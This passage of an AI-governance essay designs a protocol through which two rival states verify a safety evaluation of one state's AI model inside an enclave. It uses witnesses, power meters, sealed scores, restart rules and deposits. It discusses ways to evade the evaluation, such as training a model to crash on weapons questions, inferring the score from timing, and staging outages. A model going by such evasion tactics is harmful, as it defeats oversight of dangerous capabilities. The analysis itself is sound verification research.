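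### An arrangement for the two states

Nobody has proposed the following arrangement as a whole. It is a synthesis, and the last column shows which parts come from a source.

| Part | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical machines, from which State B picks | State A can't choose an unreliable machine | Synthesis |
| Deadlines in four stages | A lost message and a repair need different time limits | Harack and colleagues propose the reinspection rule. The stages are synthesis |
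| Five witnesses on independent routes | They help tell a broken link from a silent machine | Zikas and colleagues supply the relay. The routes are synthesis |
| Heartbeats and hourly checkpoints | They show how far the run got and let it continue | Aumann and Lindell propose the saved record. Its use here is synthesis |
| Power meters and watched doors | They help tell a power cut from frozen software | Baker and colleagues propose power sensors and Cankaya the monitoring of staff, both to catch violations |
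| Preserved hardware | Both states can examine it before anyone alters it | Harack and colleagues propose a joint test facility |
| Sealed result | Nobody can quit because of the score | Synthesis, using signed shares as Ishai and colleagues do |

State B picks one of the ten machines for the run and another as a spare. The states use the remaining eight for test runs on harmless material. In about three months, eight machines can complete the 750 failure-free runs needed to show that the usual failure rate is below 0.4%. If one of the ten machines is defective, there is only a 10% chance that State B picks it for the run.

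**The deadlines.** The lengths below are illustrative, and all count from the last heartbeat:

1. After five minutes, the witnesses record what they have received. Nobody is blamed.
2. After one hour, State A must report what it knows. "We don't know yet" is an acceptable answer.
3. After 24 hours, State A must have restarted the run or shown why it can't. Even the slow 19-hour repair at Delta would have met this limit.
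4. After seven days without a restart or a result, the attempt counts as failed.

The states could also ban interference with the heartbeats, even when the enclave keeps working. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent in the START arms control treaty, which required each side to broadcast data from its missile tests and generally not to obstruct the other's access to that data.

Five witnesses are of little use if all their messages pass through one cable. The machine could send every heartbeat over a satellite link and two cables that belong to different companies and leave the building on different sides. If contact is lost, the enclave should keep working and store its messages, so that a cut cable doesn't end the run.

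One meter measures the building's power supply and another the machine's. If the building has power and the machine has none, the cause lies between the two meters. If the machine still draws power, the enclave may have frozen or the host may have paused it. A third party should build and seal the meters, and they should record only whether the power is on, since detailed readings could reveal something about the computation.

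After an unexplained stop, State A leaves the machine where it is, and inspectors from State B and a neutral country seal the room within hours, whereas inspectors at Karaj waited 73 days. The spare machine takes over the run, so preserving the first one causes little delay. Suspect parts go to a facility that both states control, because neither would trust tests the other ran alone. Engineers there run a public model on the parts to see whether the fault returns.

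State B could block a restart by withholding its half of the checkpoint key. To prevent this, State B could give the witnesses shares of that half before the run, so that any three of them can release it to a properly attested enclave. However, State A and three dishonest witnesses could then together read the checkpoint.

### Keeping the score sealed

With a majority of reliable witnesses, the states can prevent either of them from learning the result and quitting first:

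1. The enclave reveals no partial scores. At hour 24, it encrypts the score with a new key and sends the sealed score to both states and all five witnesses.
2. It splits the key into five signed shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it, and sends one share to each witness.
3. It keeps resending until all the witnesses have signed receipts or an hour has passed.
4. At a fixed time the next day, the witnesses publish their shares, even if one of the states objects.

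Neither state can read the score before step 2, or withhold it once the reliable witnesses have their shares. If two of the five witnesses are unreliable, they can't open the score early, and the other three can open it without them. If the witnesses shouldn't learn the score either, the enclave can first encrypt a copy for each state that is due to receive it.

As the host, State A might still estimate the score during the run by watching the machine's power use and the timing of its messages. A model that refuses a dangerous question usually gives a short answer, while one that helps may write several pages. The enclave could hide the difference by asking the questions in random order, spending the same time on each, and filling any leftover time with dummy calculations, though this would make the run longer.

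Sealing the result also doesn't stop State A from withdrawing because its own tests have led it to expect a bad score.

### The four causes under this arrangement

| Cause | What the states observe | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, by switching off the machine | Heartbeats stop on every route. The building has power and the machine has none | A partition alone, frozen software and a regional power cut | A deliberate switch-off, a tripped circuit breaker or a failed power supply |
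| Crash of the scoring software | Heartbeats stop, but the machine draws power. The spare crashes at the same question | A power cut, and a defect found only in the first machine | An honest bug, or one that either state planted |
| Partition | Heartbeats stop. Later messages, signed with the old key, show that the work continued | A stop of the enclave | An accident, or interference by State A, State B or a third country |
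| Hardware fault that stops the run | A GPU reports an error before the silence and fails again in the joint tests | A partition alone, and a simple switch-off | Wear, a factory defect or deliberate damage |
| Hardware fault that changes the score | The spare gives different answers to the same questions | That both machines worked correctly | A fault in either machine, until a third one repeats the questions |

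The last row is valid only if correct machines always give identical answers. Baker and colleagues describe how software can achieve this by recording its random choices, repeating questions in their original batches, and using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding differences that arise when machines add numbers in different orders.

In the first row, inspecting the circuit breaker and the power supply may reveal the cause. If both work and the door record shows that an engineer entered the room at 17:22, a withdrawal becomes much more likely, although the engineer could still have pulled the wrong plug by mistake.

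### Staging a crash

State A could try to make a withdrawal look like an accident, for example by no longer allocating processor time to the enclave. The machine would still draw power, so the software would appear to have frozen. If the spare then processed the same question without freezing, a software bug would become less likely, although a brief hardware fault could still explain the stop. If State A turned off the cooling to damage a GPU, a sealed thermometer would record the heat, and the door record might show who had been near the controls.

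A crash hidden in the model is harder to detect. State A could train the model to answer questions about weapons with endless text, which would fill the memory and crash the program on every machine, as an accidental bug would. State B could likewise design a question to crash the scoring software and then blame the host.

The states can make such crashes pointless without finding out who planned them. The enclave gives each question a fixed amount of time and memory, skips any question that exceeds either limit, and reports the number skipped along with the score. The states agree beforehand how to count skipped questions. If State B counted each skipped question as a dangerous answer, State A would gain nothing by training the model to crash, but State B would gain by writing questions that no model could finish. The states could prevent this by first running the questions on a public model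 inside an enclave and removing any that exceeded the limits.

### Framing a rival

State B could try to make State A look guilty by flooding its connections with traffic. To succeed, State B would have to block both cables and the satellite link. The enclave would meanwhile keep working, and its stored messages would later show that nobody had switched it off.

If all the routes stayed blocked, a courier could carry the sealed score and the key shares out on a drive. Harack and colleagues suggest physically delivering encrypted files for data centres with no outside connection. Because the enclave has signed and encrypted everything on the drive, the courier can't read or change it. State B then can't make a finished run fail by cutting the link, and State A can't use a broken link as an excuse for a whole week.

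Cutting the power would be more effective. If State B's hackers shut down a substation, the meters would show that the whole building had lost power. This would make it less likely that State A's staff had switched off the machine, but it wouldn't show who had attacked the grid, or whether State A had arranged the outage. A battery and a generator would keep the run going through most outages, whatever their cause.

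State B could also try to forge evidence. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns that today's enclaves were not designed to resist attacks by great powers. If State B's spies extracted the enclave's signing key, they could sign a heartbeat that contradicted a real one, and PeerReview would treat the contradiction as proof against the machine. The two states should first compare the copies that the witnesses hold and inspect the hardware, because the enclave's signature is weaker evidence when one of the suspects may have stolen the key.

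### What joint inspection could expose

An inspection that clears State A may also reveal its secrets. Visitors could learn how State A lays out, cools and guards its data centres and where it gets its chips. The weights should be unreadable once the power is off, but an expert with physical access might find a weakness. State B has the same worry about its questions, which were in the same machine.

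The states could reduce the risk by copying an agreed list of error codes, then wiping the disks before moving the parts, but the wipe might remove the one entry that explained the failure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosures that erase a chip's secrets and signing key, and may also permanently disable the chip, when someone tampers with the enclosure. Opening such an enclosure to look for a fault could also destroy the evidence.

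Some tests are also beyond current practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes ordinary data centre inspections as feasible today, but cites an assessment that the highest level of auditing, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, is not.

As a last resort, Harack and colleagues suggest having human assessors examine secret material and report only a single yes or no. The assessors could remember what they saw, so they might afterwards have to accept limits on where they work or, in extreme cases, live in isolation for years. Such isolation would be hard to justify for one broken server, and Harack and colleagues expect it to be unworkable in most situations.

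### Rules for failures that stay unexplained

Some failures will remain unexplained even with all these precautions. The states need to agree beforehand how to handle them, because after a failure each will prefer the rule that favours it.

The states could restart a failed run, up to a limit of, say, three attempts. If 5% of runs fail innocently and the failures are independent, all three attempts will fail in about 1 case in 8,000. If an attempt that follows a failure has a 50% chance of failing too, the figure rises to 1 in 80. Lablup's experience suggests that repeated failures are common when the cause isn't fixed, so the second attempt should use the spare.

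A restart can still produce the score without a verdict about the first failure. The sealed result also prevents State A from repeating the run until it gets a score it likes. But three attempts with seven-day deadlines could delay the score by about three weeks, which might be enough time to release a model before anyone had seen its test results. To prevent this, the precautionary pause that Baker and colleagues describe could be adapted so that State A agrees not to release the model until the evaluation is complete. But State B would then have a reason to sabotage the run, since every failure would delay its rival's model.

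The states could ignore a fixed number of failures in every 100 runs and investigate only if there were more. If 0.4% of runs fail innocently, ignoring up to two failures would put an honest state under suspicion less than 1% of the time. If 5% fail innocently, the states would have to ignore up to eleven to keep that rate below 1%.

This spares the states an argument over every tripped breaker, but State A also learns how often it can withdraw without consequences. If the allowance is eleven failures and an average of five happen innocently, State A could withdraw from about six tests without exceeding it, and it could choose the six it feared most. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, so that a state can't combine many ambiguous violations into a serious one. The states could also set a separate, smaller allowance for the most important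 tests.

Under a rule of liability whatever the cause, State A pays if the evaluation produces no score, and nobody has to prove why it failed. Blockchains already use such a rule for validators, who can lose part of their deposits.

| Network | Penalty for silence | Penalty for contradictory signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, since its upgrade of May 2025 | Somewhat less than the validator would have earned by voting. The loss grows if the network can't finalise blocks for more than four epochs, or about 26 minutes | Expulsion and an initial loss of 1/4,096 of the deposit. Validators lose everything if a third of all deposits are involved at about the same time |
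| Cosmos Hub, with its 2025 settings | 0.01% of the stake and a suspension of at least ten minutes for missing more than 95% of the last 10,000 blocks | 5% of the stake and permanent exclusion |

Neither network investigates why a validator went silent. A validator whose data centre has flooded pays as much as one whose operator has lost interest, which is tolerable because the penalty is small. The networks can punish contradictory signatures more harshly because the signatures themselves are proof. However, operators have also produced them by accident, such as by running the same key on a main machine and a backup. Ethereum's sliding scale penalises such isolated mistakes lightly and a coordinated attack heavily.

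Small penalties deter Ethereum validators from staying silent because each validator votes 225 times a day, so the losses add up. The two states' evaluation, however, produces only one score, and State A might gladly pay a small fine to suppress it.

Deposit protocols for secure computation use larger sums. In a Bitcoin lottery designed in 2014, each player commits to a secret number and puts down a deposit. A player who doesn't reveal the number by the deadline loses the deposit to the others, even if the only cause was a computer crash.

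If suppressing a bad score is worth $200 million to State A, a deposit has to be larger than that to deter it from withdrawing. If State A lost $200 million after any failed run, an honest State A would pay an average of $10 million per run at a 5% failure rate and $800,000 at a 0.4% rate. If it lost the deposit only after three failed attempts, the average cost at the 5% rate would be $25,000 if failures were independent and $2.5 million if they tended to repeat. Even when the average is low, the penalty is unfair to an honest state that is unlucky, because that state would lose the full $200 million.

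It also matters who receives the money. In the lottery, the deposit goes to the other players. If State B received State A's $200 million, it would have a strong reason to cut the power. Ethereum and the Cosmos Hub avoid most of this problem by destroying the penalties. The two states could go further by each putting down a deposit, with both deposits lost if three attempts produced no score. Neither state could then profit directly from causing a failure, but an innocent state would pay for its rival's sabotage, and a third country could harm both with a single attack.

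The states could reasonably combine these measures by restarting first, on the spare machine, and taking the deposits only after the third failed attempt. The allowance would apply across many evaluations, and exceeding it would lead to closer inspection rather than a fine. The states would still have to agree on the size of the deposits. State B might want a sum large enough to deter the worst withdrawal it could imagine, while State A would worry about losing its deposit if its own machines failed three times in a row.
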